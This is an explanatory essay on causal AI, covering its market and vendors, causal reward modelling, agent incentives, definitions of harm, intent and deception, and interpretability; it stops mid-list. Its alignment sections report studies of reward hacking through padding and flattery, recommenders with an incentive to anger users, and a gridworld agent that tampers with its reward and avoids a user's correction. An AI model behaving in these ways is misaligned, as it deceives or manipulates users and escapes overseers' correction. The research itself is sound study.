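In causaLens' *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, an interview with Matovski, Pearl says that drug developers should look for people who would recover with a drug but not without it. A trial alone cannot show how many such people there are, but Pearl points out that combining it with ordinary records narrows the range. Suppose a trial at the invented hospital finds that 65% of patients recover with treatment and 55% without, and nobody has recorded severity. The treatment must make the difference for at least 10% of patients, the gap between the two rates, and for at most 45%, because the other 55% would recover without it. The hospital's records lower the upper limit to 40%, because every such patient must appear in them as either treated and recovered (25% of all patients) or untreated and not recovered (15%).

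Pearl says he would still have to convince the FDA, the US drug regulator, and expects this to be hard. He first named medicine as the industry that causal reasoning would transform, then added that marketing might come earlier because medicine is conservative.

An online retailer may not need a causal system to set prices, because it can test them directly. Pearl uses pricing as an example of a question that past records cannot answer. Suppose a retailer charges $12 for an umbrella on wet days and sells 90, but charges $10 on dry days and sells 50. Its records seem to show that a higher price increases sales. An online retailer can avoid this mistake by showing each price to visitors chosen at random. If 5% of visitors buy at the lower price and 4.5% at the higher one, the test needs about 29,000 visitors per price to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of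 significance. A busy website could get that many in a day and repeat the test whenever conditions changed.

Some pricing questions are hard to answer by experiment. Matovski asks what happens if a competitor sells toothpaste at $1.50, and no retailer can randomise its competitors' prices. A short test also can't show whether higher prices drive customers away over several years. A retailer might pay for causal analysis of such questions, but few of its pricing decisions depend on them.

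A factory with twenty furnaces will never get 29,000 trials of a new setting, and one bad trial could ruin a furnace. Its records may lack the failures that matter most. Matovski gives the example of a cable that connects two moving parts and has never broken. A program trained on the records has no examples of what a break would do, but an engineer can add the connection to a causal model by hand. Engineers have long used physical simulations, which, much like a structural causal model, compute how each part behaves from whatever acts on it. Causal learning therefore has more to offer where nobody can simulate the plant well, for example because a fault could come from any of hundreds of machines. General-purpose models are not yet a reliable alternative there, judging by how often they failed to repair the simulated systems in *ACED*.

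### What buyers can use instead

Large companies can do causal analysis themselves, so this work need not bring any revenue to companies that sell causal AI. *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact* (Guo, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford conference at which Bahareh Azarnoush described how Netflix evaluates AI systems that help with trailers, artwork and dubbing. Language models score the material for qualities such as tone and clarity, and Netflix then estimates how these qualities affect viewing and whether members keep subscribing.

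Such teams can sometimes manage without an experiment. At the same conference, Emma Brunskill described joint work with Khan Academy and economists on whether an online maths product improves pupils' scores. Keen pupils may use the product more, so comparing heavy and light users could mislead. The researchers used classmates' usage as a stand-in for a pupil's own. They also checked reading scores, which a maths product should not affect, and the result supported their assumptions.

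Free software does much of the routine work. DoWhy, an open-source library that began at Microsoft Research, takes a causal diagram from the user, works out whether the data can identify the effect, estimates it and checks the estimate. One check replaces the real treatment with a random label, which should have no effect. This catches some mistakes but not a missing confounder. If the invented hospital had not recorded severity, the estimate would be that treatment lowers the recovery rate by twenty points. With random labels, about 60% of patients in each group would have recovered, so the estimate would pass the check despite having the wrong sign. A paid product can't recover the missing information from those records either.

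Someone still has to draw a sensible causal diagram, and few people are trained to do it. Pearl guessed that one or two people a year complete a PhD in causal reasoning, compared with perhaps 5,000 in data science. This shortage helps vendors, who can sell expertise along with their software.

Language-model agents that write code and call libraries such as DoWhy would weaken that advantage. Emre Kıcıman of Microsoft Research says in *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, that combining language models with human oversight has halved the time needed to design high-quality analyses. The models handle "the tedious, obvious parts", while people must still judge what might be missing. Checking the agents also takes expert time. Guo and colleagues report that Snowflake, a data company, still needs experts to write and verify tests for its data-analysis agents.

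### The size of the market

The market-research firm MarketsandMarkets, in *Causal AI Market worth $761.4 million by 2031* (2026), estimates the causal AI market at $158.7 million in 2026, up from $110.7 million in 2025, and forecasts $761.4 million for 2031. These figures come from a single firm's press release advertising a paid report. "Causal AI" also has no agreed definition, and the vendors the firm lists sell products ranging from simulated patients to advertising measurement.

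By comparison, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about 4,600 times as much, but the investments cover data centres and other long-lived assets that will support many products for years, while the smaller figure estimates one year's sales of one kind of product.

MarketsandMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Market worth $3,638.08 billion by 2033* (2026) provides a closer comparison. It puts the whole AI market at about $602 billion in 2026, so causal AI would account for about 0.03% of it. If the whole market grew at a steady rate to the 2033 forecast, causal AI's share would still be below 0.04% in 2031.

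Sales figures probably understate how much causal analysis companies do, since free software and in-house work don't count as sales. Some investors also expect the market to grow far beyond its current size. Alembic, which sells causal analysis to large companies, raised $145 million in November 2025, more than MarketsandMarkets' estimate for the whole market that year.

### What three companies sell

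In 2023, Matovski presented causal AI as AI's next frontier. He told Albergotti that a causal model could sometimes work with as few as 20 data points, or even none, because people can supply the causal relations. This is possible, but a model built without data can be no more accurate than its builder's beliefs.

Two years later, causaLens (2025) launched a "Digital Worker Factory" for building AI agents that carry out whole business processes. Its current product page, *Digital Knowledge Workers*, lists causal reasoning as one of several reliability features, alongside human approval and automatic scoring. According to Business Wire, the pharmaceutical services company Syneos Health uses these agents to choose which healthcare providers to target and to plan sales territories. The change of product is consistent with weak demand for causal models on their own, although the boom in language-model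 agents might have attracted causaLens even if its earlier business was healthy.

The German company kausable is trying to sell a more general technology. It raised €12 million in seed funding in July 2026, and its founders told Tech.eu that they train a model once on artificial cause-and-effect systems, much as Robertson and colleagues did with Do-PFN. They say the model can adapt to a new system from a few examples, without retraining. Their first demonstration, TipPFN, forecasts sudden changes such as epileptic seizures and power cuts. The founders say they tested it in 15 domains, and that it predicted how close a real electrical grid was to a blackout even though its training data included no electrical grids.

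If these claims hold up, the transfer from simulations to real data is impressive. But forecasting a blackout is different from knowing what would prevent it. A direct test of the causal claim would be to have the model predict what would happen if the grid's operator disconnected some customers, then compare the prediction with the result. kausable has nine employees, is still mainly a research company and plans pilot projects with customers over the next year. It thinks it can sell demand forecasting earlier, while it develops the broader platform.

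Some products use "causal" in a much looser sense. Causal Dynamics Lab (2026) announced Cielara Code, a tool that helps AI coding agents find the part of a program they need to change. Its "causal graph" records what the code does, who owns it and how its parts depend on one another. Dependencies carry some causal information, since a change to one function can affect any function that calls it. But ownership is not a cause of this kind, and a structural causal model would also specify what each change does.

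The company reports that Cielara Code found the right place to edit with an accuracy of 0.774, compared with 0.738 for Anthropic's Claude Code. This comparison doesn't test whether the tool can predict the effects of an edit. The company says in its press release that its platform predicts how changes will behave, but that full simulation of their effects is still to come. On this evidence, Cielara Code is a useful map of a program but not yet a causal system in the technical sense.

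Another company, Traversal, does aim to use causal inference to find the root causes of software outages. Anish Agarwal, who presented its work at the Stanford conference, acknowledged that records of past outages are private, noisy and often only partly correct, which makes such a product hard to evaluate. The name Causal Labs can also mislead, since Fortune (2026) reports that the company builds models for weather prediction, where most customers need only an accurate forecast.

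### The argument for redirecting investment

*AI world models need to understand cause and effect* (2026), a Financial Times opinion piece by the chair of the company SpaceTime Labs, argues that the AI industry should turn some of its attention from ever larger data centres to causal world models. It argues that larger versions of today's models will not be enough, and that even models trained on video copy how the world looks without learning what would happen if conditions changed. Cities such as São Paulo have to plan for extreme weather that has never happened there. Breeders of drought-resistant crops need to know how soil, genes, water and pests affect one another, which past harvests do not reveal.

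These examples meet the conditions for causal learning well. Nobody can run an experiment on a flood in São Paulo, and a mistake could kill people. But many of the people who would benefit have little money, and a good flood plan protects everyone in the city whether they pay for it or not. Private demand could therefore stay small even if the piece is right about the value of causal models, which is a reason for governments and charities to fund them. The piece is less convincing about the limits of current AI, because recent language models can solve some causal problems that cannot have been in their training data.

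The piece also claims that causal models could be "orders of magnitude more efficient" to train and use, because they would follow plausible causes instead of testing trillions of correlations. It gives no measurements to support this, and counting parameters does not establish it either, as the earlier example of twenty variables showed. Matovski told Albergotti that a causal diagram takes less data to learn than a correlation but much more computation. Do-PFN took little compute to train, but it does a narrow task. A general model of the physical world could need a lot of compute, whether or not it is causal. Fortune (2026) reports that training world models takes far more computing power than training today's language models.

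### Narrow tools or general systems?

Current demand favours narrow tools. MarketsandMarkets expects the fastest growth, 42.4% a year, in software that compares possible decisions, such as changes to prices or capacity. Customers want answers about their own business, and someone has to check the assumptions behind those answers case by case. A diagram of one company's supply chain may be of little use to another, and neither company would pay extra for a system that also handled medical questions.

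General systems could become more profitable if each new case cost less. Andreas Unseld of UVC Partners, which co-led kausable's funding round, says that applying AI to each industrial system is slow and expensive, and that kausable's approach removes most of that effort. Suppose a custom model costs €200,000 per customer, while a general one costs €12 million to develop and then €50,000 per customer. The general model becomes cheaper after 80 customers. But developers can achieve these savings only if the simulated systems used in training resemble the customers' real ones. Do-PFN's estimates were far off on the job-training data, so developers can't assume that resemblance.

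Researchers have broader ambitions than most customers. *Toward Causal Foundation World Models* (Yang, 2026) sets out a programme for systems that could work in healthcare, robotics and scientific discovery. *How Can Causal AI Benefit World Models?* argues that world models need causal science to cope with new conditions and to learn from less data. Neither paper describes a product that customers already buy.

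Demand for general causal ability would most plausibly come from the market for robots and other AI agents. People who buy a household robot want it to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, even if they have no interest in causal diagrams. If Richens and Everitt's theorem is a good guide to real systems, a robot needs some causal knowledge to be that reliable. But this demand would not necessarily favour companies that build in causal structure. Odyssey, a world-model company described in Fortune, is trying to learn cause and effect directly from video, and customers will probably buy whichever robot works best for its price.

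## How causal models could change alignment techniques

A household robot that works well in an unfamiliar kitchen may still do things its owner would not have agreed to. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Developers mostly approach it by scoring a system's behaviour and training the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Causal models could help developers base the scores on the right things and predict which behaviour a scoring rule will encourage. They also offer exact definitions of harm, intent and deception, which developers need if they want to train systems to avoid these or test whether they do.

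### How a reward model comes to favour long answers

To train a chatbot, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices. The usual formula is

P(people choose answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a lead of one point means that people choose the answer 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

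Suppose people care only about how thorough an answer is, and the more thorough answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that only counted words would predict 80% of the choices correctly. Thoroughness is a confounder because it makes an answer both longer and more likely to be chosen. The correlation does no harm as long as the reward model only predicts choices between existing answers. But a chatbot in training can make its answers longer without making them more thorough. In the notation of the hospital example, the reward model has learned P(chosen | length), and training treats this as if it were P(chosen | do(length)). The chatbot learns to raise its scores by padding its answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

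Programs that learn by copying people can make the same mistake, known as causal confusion. Suppose nurses at the invented hospital put a red wristband on each patient the doctor has decided to treat. A program could match the doctors' recorded decisions perfectly by treating every patient who has a wristband. If it replaced the doctors, it would treat nobody, because without the doctors' decisions, no patient would get a wristband.

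### Penalising a known correlate

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want the score to stay the same if an irrelevant factor changes and everything it doesn't affect stays as it was. Training on this directly would require counterfactual answers, such as the 50-word version of a 100-word answer, which are hard to produce. They therefore sort the answers into groups by length and penalise the reward model if its scores are distributed differently in different groups:

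training loss = errors in predicting people's choices + λ × differences in scores between groups

A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. A second version applies the penalty separately to the answers people chose and the answers they rejected, so longer answers can still score higher overall if people chose them more often.

To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. In each question, the user suggests an answer but is unsure about it. The researchers added "Yes, you are right" to the start of the preferred reply with 80% probability, and otherwise to the start of the rejected one. They then sampled 50 replies to each test question. All 50 contained the phrase for 93% of the questions with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the basic penalty and 20% with separate penalties.

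The improvement may be much smaller than it looks. A chatbot that used the phrase in 97% of its replies would use it 50 times in a row only about 22% of the time (0.97^50). The fall from 93% to 20% could mean that the chatbot went from using the phrase in nearly every reply to using it in 97% of them. The users' suggested answers were also correct, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but not that a chatbot would contradict a user who was wrong.

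The penalty can also reduce accuracy. In another test, models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data where every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food or acting. On restaurant reviews, both versions of the penalty raised accuracy above 90%. On film reviews, separate penalties reduced the bias most but cut accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept from 74% to 58%, while the basic penalty raised it to 88%. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work, so a developer would have to try both versions.

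A more fundamental problem is that requiring equal scores for long and short answers is justified only if length is unrelated to the qualities that matter. Suppose a thorough answer deserves 2 points and any other answer 0, and that 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are thorough. The correct scores then average 1.6 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones. These scores already meet Wang and colleagues' goal, since padding an answer would not change its score, but the basic penalty would still push the two averages together.

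### Naming the good qualities instead

Wang and colleagues' method requires developers to name every factor they want the reward model to ignore. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method in which a language model instead names the qualities that should count, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model also rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities. For example, the reward model might learn to score an answer higher than a copy with a factual error.

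Pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways are harder to produce, because rewriting an answer's style tends to change its content too. Crome avoids this problem by placing two answers under an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Two explanations of photosynthesis are equally useless to someone who asked about tax, even if one is more accurate, so the reward model should not score the longer or better formatted one higher.

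Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better of two answers. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy was 81.2% after ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, and 87.8% with Crome. Crome's advantage over ordinary training was largest on safety, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1%, but was also large on reasoning and difficult chat questions. In some other set-ups, Crome did up to three points worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions.

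Crome's scores still depend heavily on wording. Changes that should make no difference, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, reduced its accuracy by about 20%, compared with 22% for RRM. It also seems to benefit from the judgement of the language model that writes the pairs. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with a weaker open model, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They reasonably take the remaining lead as evidence that the method itself helps.

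They also prove that, in an idealised case, the reward model's error depends mainly on the number of relevant qualities and hardly at all on the number of irrelevant features. This would be very useful, since nobody can list all the irrelevant features. But the proof assumes that the relevant qualities don't affect the irrelevant features, and thoroughness, which is relevant, often makes answers longer, even though length itself is irrelevant.

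### Letting the network separate them

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method meant to avoid naming either kind of feature. Inside a reward model, a network turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers. CausalRM converts this list into two parts, one meant to hold the causes of people's choices and the other everything else. Only the first part determines the score. A second predictor estimates people's choices from the other part, and training changes the network to make this predictor fail. The two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original list, while a penalty limits how much each can hold.

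The table compares CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two earlier methods that also try to filter out irrelevant information, but without this division. The last row shows how much accuracy each lost when the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" mostly to preferred answers in training, but equally often to preferred and rejected answers in the test.

| | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
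|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred maths answer, familiar sources | 67.9% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| Picks the preferred maths answer, new sources | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Maths accuracy of the language model trained with it, familiar sources | 67.8% | 72.5% | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Maths accuracy of the language model trained with it, new sources | 83.1% | 88.5% | 49.9% | 89.6% |
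| Accuracy lost to the planted phrase, familiar dialogue | 11.4 points | 8.9 points | 4.0 points | 1.7 points |

CausalRM does best in every row, although GoalRM gives the trained language model most of the same benefit. The result for the planted phrase is the most impressive, but it is hard to explain with the method's causal argument. The phrase predicted people's choices in the training data. Training moves whatever predicts those choices into the first part and out of the second, so the phrase should have ended up in the part that determines the score. The limit on information may keep the phrase's influence small, since InfoRM has a similar limit without the division and lost only 4.0 points.

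The network can't learn from these data alone that the phrase is irrelevant, because people who really liked the phrase could have made exactly the same choices. This is another example of the limit described by the hierarchy theorem. The labels "causal" and "non-causal" therefore describe what the designers hope each part will learn in training.

### Who decides what should count?

The main objection to causal reward models is that someone has to specify which attributes are causal. More information alone would not solve this, because people may reward length or flattery for its own sake. Wang and colleagues' own diagram has an arrow directly from the unwanted factor to the person's choice. If developers added compliments to randomly chosen answers and approval went up, that would show that flattery causes approval, so a correct causal model of the raters would include it.

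Developers have to decide that a feature should not count before they can remove it from the score, and they can't settle that by experimenting on the raters. Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a footnote, which explains that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true. The decision is often easy, since few developers want padding or flattery. Unwanted features that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Crome offers some protection against those, but it relies on another language model to determine what makes an answer good.

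### When changing the user pays

A score can also measure exactly what developers asked for and still encourage the wrong behaviour. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) studies this problem with causal influence diagrams. In one example, a recommender system chooses posts and gets a reward for clicks. An arrow runs from posts to clicks, because people click on posts that interest them. Another path runs from posts to the user's later opinions and then to clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the recommender can get more clicks by showing posts that stir up emotion.

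Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X as follows. Take a policy that maximises expected utility. Now recompute its expected utility with one change: X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else responds to the original decision. There is an incentive to control X if, for every best policy,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

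They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The user's original opinions affect clicks but are not on such a path, because the recommender acts too late to change them. The user's later opinions are on one. The test can rule out an incentive without any numbers, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, since the effect along it may be zero.

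Similar diagrams can show which facts a system has reason to respond to. In another of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades, so the most accurate predictor will respond indirectly to race. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so the predictor has no reason to use it. The university can remove the incentive to respond to race by withholding the name of the school. If a system has a shutdown button, designers would want it to have an incentive to respond to the button.

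### Leaving one path out of the objective

Some invented numbers show how designers could remove the recommender's incentive. An angry post is slightly less likely than a calm one to get a click, but it makes the user angry, and angry users click more on the next ten posts:

| | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks on this post | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Expected clicks on the next ten posts | 5 | 8 |
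| Total | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Total with opinions as they would be after a calm post | 5.6 | 5.5 |

A recommender that maximises the ordinary total shows the angry post. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to count only the effects that do not pass through the user's opinions. The value of an action a becomes

value(a) = E[U if the system does a, with opinions as they would be under a default action]

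With the calm post as the default, this calculation gives the last row of the table, and the recommender shows the calm post. Changing the user's opinions cannot increase the calculated value, because the calculation uses the same opinions whichever post the recommender chooses.

The system can still respond when opinions change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short one 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. If the objective leaves out effects that pass through the person's position, the agent takes the long route, because it calculates as if the short one would still be blocked after a push. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short route.

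Designers can choose the default by simulating what a trusted policy would do, estimating how opinions would develop by themselves, or keeping opinions fixed at their starting point. Everitt and colleagues had already proposed a version of the last option, in which the recommender's reward is the number of clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three defaults slowed the change in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still changed, as they did even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

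So the method removes the incentive to change opinions, but pursuing clicks in other ways can still have side effects. If the posts a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them, the recommender may radicalise the user with no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require that unintended influence be unlikely to cause harm, but they see no general way to prove this.

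### The designer needs the right diagram

The method can fail if the causal diagram omits a path. Suppose only two of the three extra clicks after an angry post come from the user's opinions, and the third comes from a new habit of checking the site. If the designer left habits out of the diagram, the objective still counts that third click. The angry post is then worth 0.5 + 5 + 1 = 6.5, more than the calm post's 5.6, so the recommender shows the angry post.

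Everitt and colleagues concede that designers must know the causal relationships, but point out that many of these follow from how the designers built the system and its objective. For example, a designer knows which inputs the program receives and how it counts clicks. This knowledge helps much less with the causal path that matters, which runs through the user's mind.

Even with the right diagram, the designer has to estimate the values. The angry post's value in the last row is for a user who has seen that post but has the opinions of someone who saw the calm one, and no such user exists. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot identify such quantities when effects extend over several steps. A simulator can compute them, but the answers depend on how closely it resembles real users, as with Do-PFN. Someone also has to decide which parts of the world the system should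 have no incentive to control, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

### Defining intent and deception

Farquhar and colleagues describe the resulting system as one that does not intend to change the user's opinions. Causal models can make this description precise. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes the outcomes that are its reasons for choosing its policy. The intuitive test in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) is whether the agent would be willing to choose a different policy if those outcomes were going to happen anyway.

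The ordinary recommender shows the angry post. If the user were going to become angry anyway, the calm post would bring 0.6 + 8 = 8.6 clicks and the angry one 0.5 + 8 = 8.5, so the recommender would switch to the calm post. By this definition, it intended to make the user angry. The test depends only on what the system would choose, so the recommender does not need to have feelings or think about anger.

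The 2023 paper applies the test to a bluff. A defender is either strong or weak, and an attacker sees only whether it defends or retreats. The attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. Suppose a weak defender gets 3 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for retreating. It defends, because defending earns 3 points and retreating earns only 1. If the attacker were certain not to attack, retreating would earn 4 points and the weak defender would retreat. The weak defender therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.

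Deception can then be defined as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. The 2023 paper uses definitions of belief and intention that refer only to behaviour, so a tester could apply them to an AI system without reading its internal states. But researchers are still correcting these definitions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* finds that an earlier definition of intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could count an outcome as intended even if the agent had no influence over it, and could miss outcomes that were clearly the agent's reason for acting.

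### Defining harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that a definition of harm has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a formula. Let H be 1 if an outcome is harmful and 0 if it is not. The expected harm of a decision d₁, compared with a baseline d₀ in circumstances c, is

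Ω(d₁, d₀, c) = E[H if the decision had been d₁ | H = 0, d₀, c]

This is the probability that d₁ would have turned out badly in a case where d₀ turned out well. The probability comes from the agent's own model of the world, so an agent with a mistaken model may expect no harm where there is a lot.

Neither the records nor any randomised trial can determine how much harm (Ω) treatment would have done to a severely ill patient at the invented hospital who recovered without it. Two accounts of the severe cases fit all of this data. In the first, treatment never harms anyone, so Ω = 0. In the second, nobody who recovers without treatment would have recovered with it, so Ω = 1. The data also allow any value in between, even though Ω is defined exactly.

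The difference can affect real decisions. Richens, Beard and Thompson used data from a randomised drug trial to compare ways of choosing doses. They report that the standard method, which relies on treatment effects, chose unnecessarily harmful doses, while their own method found significantly less harmful doses that worked just as well. The result presumably depends partly on the assumptions of their dose-response model, which trial data alone cannot fully confirm. They also claim to prove that standard learning algorithms without counterfactual reasoning will follow harmful policies after some distribution shifts.

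Not everyone defines harm as being worse off than one would otherwise have been. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, but a second nurse would have given the same drug if the first had not. The patient would have been no better off without the first nurse's mistake, so a simple counterfactual definition implies that the first nurse did no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead defines harm by what actually caused the outcome and how that outcome compares with a default level of utility. This definition avoids the problem of the second nurse but requires someone to choose the default.

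Critics object that the causal models these definitions need are rarely available outside simulations. Richens and Everitt reply that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned such a model, which people could in principle recover from its behaviour. This may help with intent, because the test for intent depends on what the agent would do if an outcome were fixed. Evaluators could fix the outcome in a simulation and see whether the agent changes its policy, provided that it knows the outcome is fixed. The reply is less convincing for harm, because their theorem covers only the effects of interventions, and the two accounts of the severe patients agree about those effects.

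### When tampering really does raise the reward

Causal knowledge can correct a system's reliance on a spurious correlation, but it cannot correct a wrong goal. A recommender that promotes angry posts to get clicks relies on a real causal effect, because angry posts do bring more clicks. The same is true of a chatbot that flatters users who like flattery.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies an extreme case, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward. In the paper's example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want it to gain a point for each diamond in a goal area and lose one for each rock, but the program starts with the signs reversed. A user corrects the signs if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip either sign itself by standing on a certain tile.

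An agent that maximises its observed reward will make both signs positive and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it gets 3 points, although the designers would have given it 1 − 2 = −1. The agent's action really does affect the reward function and, through it, the reward, so a correct causal model includes that path, and better causal knowledge would give the agent no reason to stop.

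Everitt and colleagues examine remedies that change the agent's objective. The agent can evaluate future states with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by altering the function later. But if it also expects a correction to change its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the example, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function would control all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected on the way and collects diamonds.

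Another remedy is to evaluate states with the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the user's choice, much as Farquhar's recommender gains nothing by changing opinions. It may still have an incentive to learn what the user would have chosen, which could be useful but could also lead it to interrogate the user by force.

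These remedies depend on assumptions that designers could easily overlook. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or systems can inspect the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The remedies also protect a reward function from tampering without making it a good one. If the program rewards rocks and nobody corrects it, an agent that never tampers will keep collecting rocks.

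## Whether causal models make AI systems easier to interpret

People could correct an agent that collects rocks instead of diamonds much sooner if they could see how it chose its actions. Many people expect causal models to help with this, but they may mean that a causal diagram is readable in itself, that people can extract a causal model from a trained agent's behaviour, or that causal methods can explain what happens inside a neural network. Each claim needs its own evidence, because researchers can study a network causally without producing a readable diagram, or draw a readable diagram that doesn't describe any network.

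### Do the labels on a diagram mean anything?

The invented hospital's diagram has three variables and three arrows. A doctor with no training in statistics could see that severity affects both treatment and recovery, and could object if an important variable, such as age, were missing. The doctor could also see which part of the diagram a new treatment policy would change. A neural network trained on the same records might predict recovery just as well, but the doctor could not check its weights in this way.

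The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes that causal models are easier to interpret in a forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He uses a diagram in the style of Pearl, in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The same diagram and mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the variable names, a program running the model would calculate exactly as before, but a reader would no longer know what the model was about.

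For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a system's internal quantities to things in the world, and this is as hard for an unlabelled node in a causal model as for an unlabelled neuron. Labels can even mislead, because people who see "sprinkler" on a node may think they know what it represents. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned a similar assumption, that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

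How much this matters depends on where the labels come from and how many there are. Suppose a hospital team draws a diagram of ten variables. There are only 45 pairs, so the team could discuss every possible arrow in an afternoon. Each label also refers to a known procedure. For example, "severity" might be the score a nurse enters on a form, and anyone who doubts the label can watch how nurses fill in the form.

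Suppose a program learns 5,000 yes-or-no variables from scans and doctors' notes, each with five direct causes. The causal diagram has 25,000 arrows, and since five causes have 2^5 = 32 combinations, the model has 160,000 probabilities. Someone has to label each variable by looking at the cases in which it is "yes". They might label a variable "severity" because it is "yes" for most severe cases, when it actually tracks whether the patient arrived by ambulance. At ten minutes per label, this would take over 800 hours, and the labels might still not fit at another hospital.

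A reviewer of Wentworth's post makes a similar point about size. A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but people can't really interpret a model with a trillion parameters or one with a quadrillion.

The large diagram keeps one advantage because its arrows describe how the program calculates. An auditor can ignore any variable with no path to the program's decision, whatever the variable is called. But people find causal diagrams readable mostly because they are small and drawn by hand, and a system with broad abilities would probably need a large one that isn't drawn by hand.

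### Extracting a model from an agent's behaviour

A trained network has no such diagram, but Richens and Everitt proved that a sufficiently robust agent's choices determine one. To use this result, a tester has to know which variables to ask about, change them (or simulate the change), tell the agent what changed, and ask enough questions. In the earlier guessing game, the tester found each probability by adjusting a mixture of interventions until the agent changed its guess. If each guess halves the remaining range, seven guesses locate the switching point to within 1%. A variable with three possible yes-or-no causes has eight combinations to test, which takes 56 guesses. Ten possible causes take 7,168 guesses, and twenty take about 7.3 million. A tester who already knew most of the diagram would need far fewer guesses but would learn less from them.

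The 2025 method of Richens and colleagues doesn't require changing the environment, because the tester only offers the agent choices between goals. Their test environment has 20 states and 5 actions, so a complete model of it has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, many of them zero. If each took 50 choices to estimate, the tester would have to offer 100,000 choices. This is easy with a simulated agent, which only has to pick an action each time.

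More capable agents gave more accurate models. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in the longest goals an agent could pursue with an average regret of only 4%. An agent that could manage goals four times as long therefore gave a model with about half the error.

Extracting a complete model is much harder in larger environments. An environment with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and with five actions a complete model would contain about 5.5 trillion probabilities. The tester must also know the states in advance, because every question refers to them. Richens and colleagues knew them because they had generated the environment, but nobody has such a list for a real kitchen. A tester could more realistically extract a few beliefs that matter, such as a robot's estimate of how likely a cup is to break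 if the robot lets go of it.

The method needs only the agent's choices, which is an important advantage over looking inside the network. An outside auditor could use it on a system whose developer keeps the weights secret. It also avoids an ambiguity that arises when researchers train a second program to read a network's internal states, since the knowledge they find may be partly in that program.

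The procedure recovers an approximation of the real environment, but an auditor may care more about what the agent wrongly believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. If the agent plans badly, this assumption fails, and its planning mistakes could look like false beliefs.

### Swapping one internal state

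Researchers with access to a network can test an explanation of it directly. Causal abstraction is a tested correspondence between a simple causal model and the network's internal workings. Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c, and we suspect that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The standard test is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3. It answers 6, and in the simple model S is 3.
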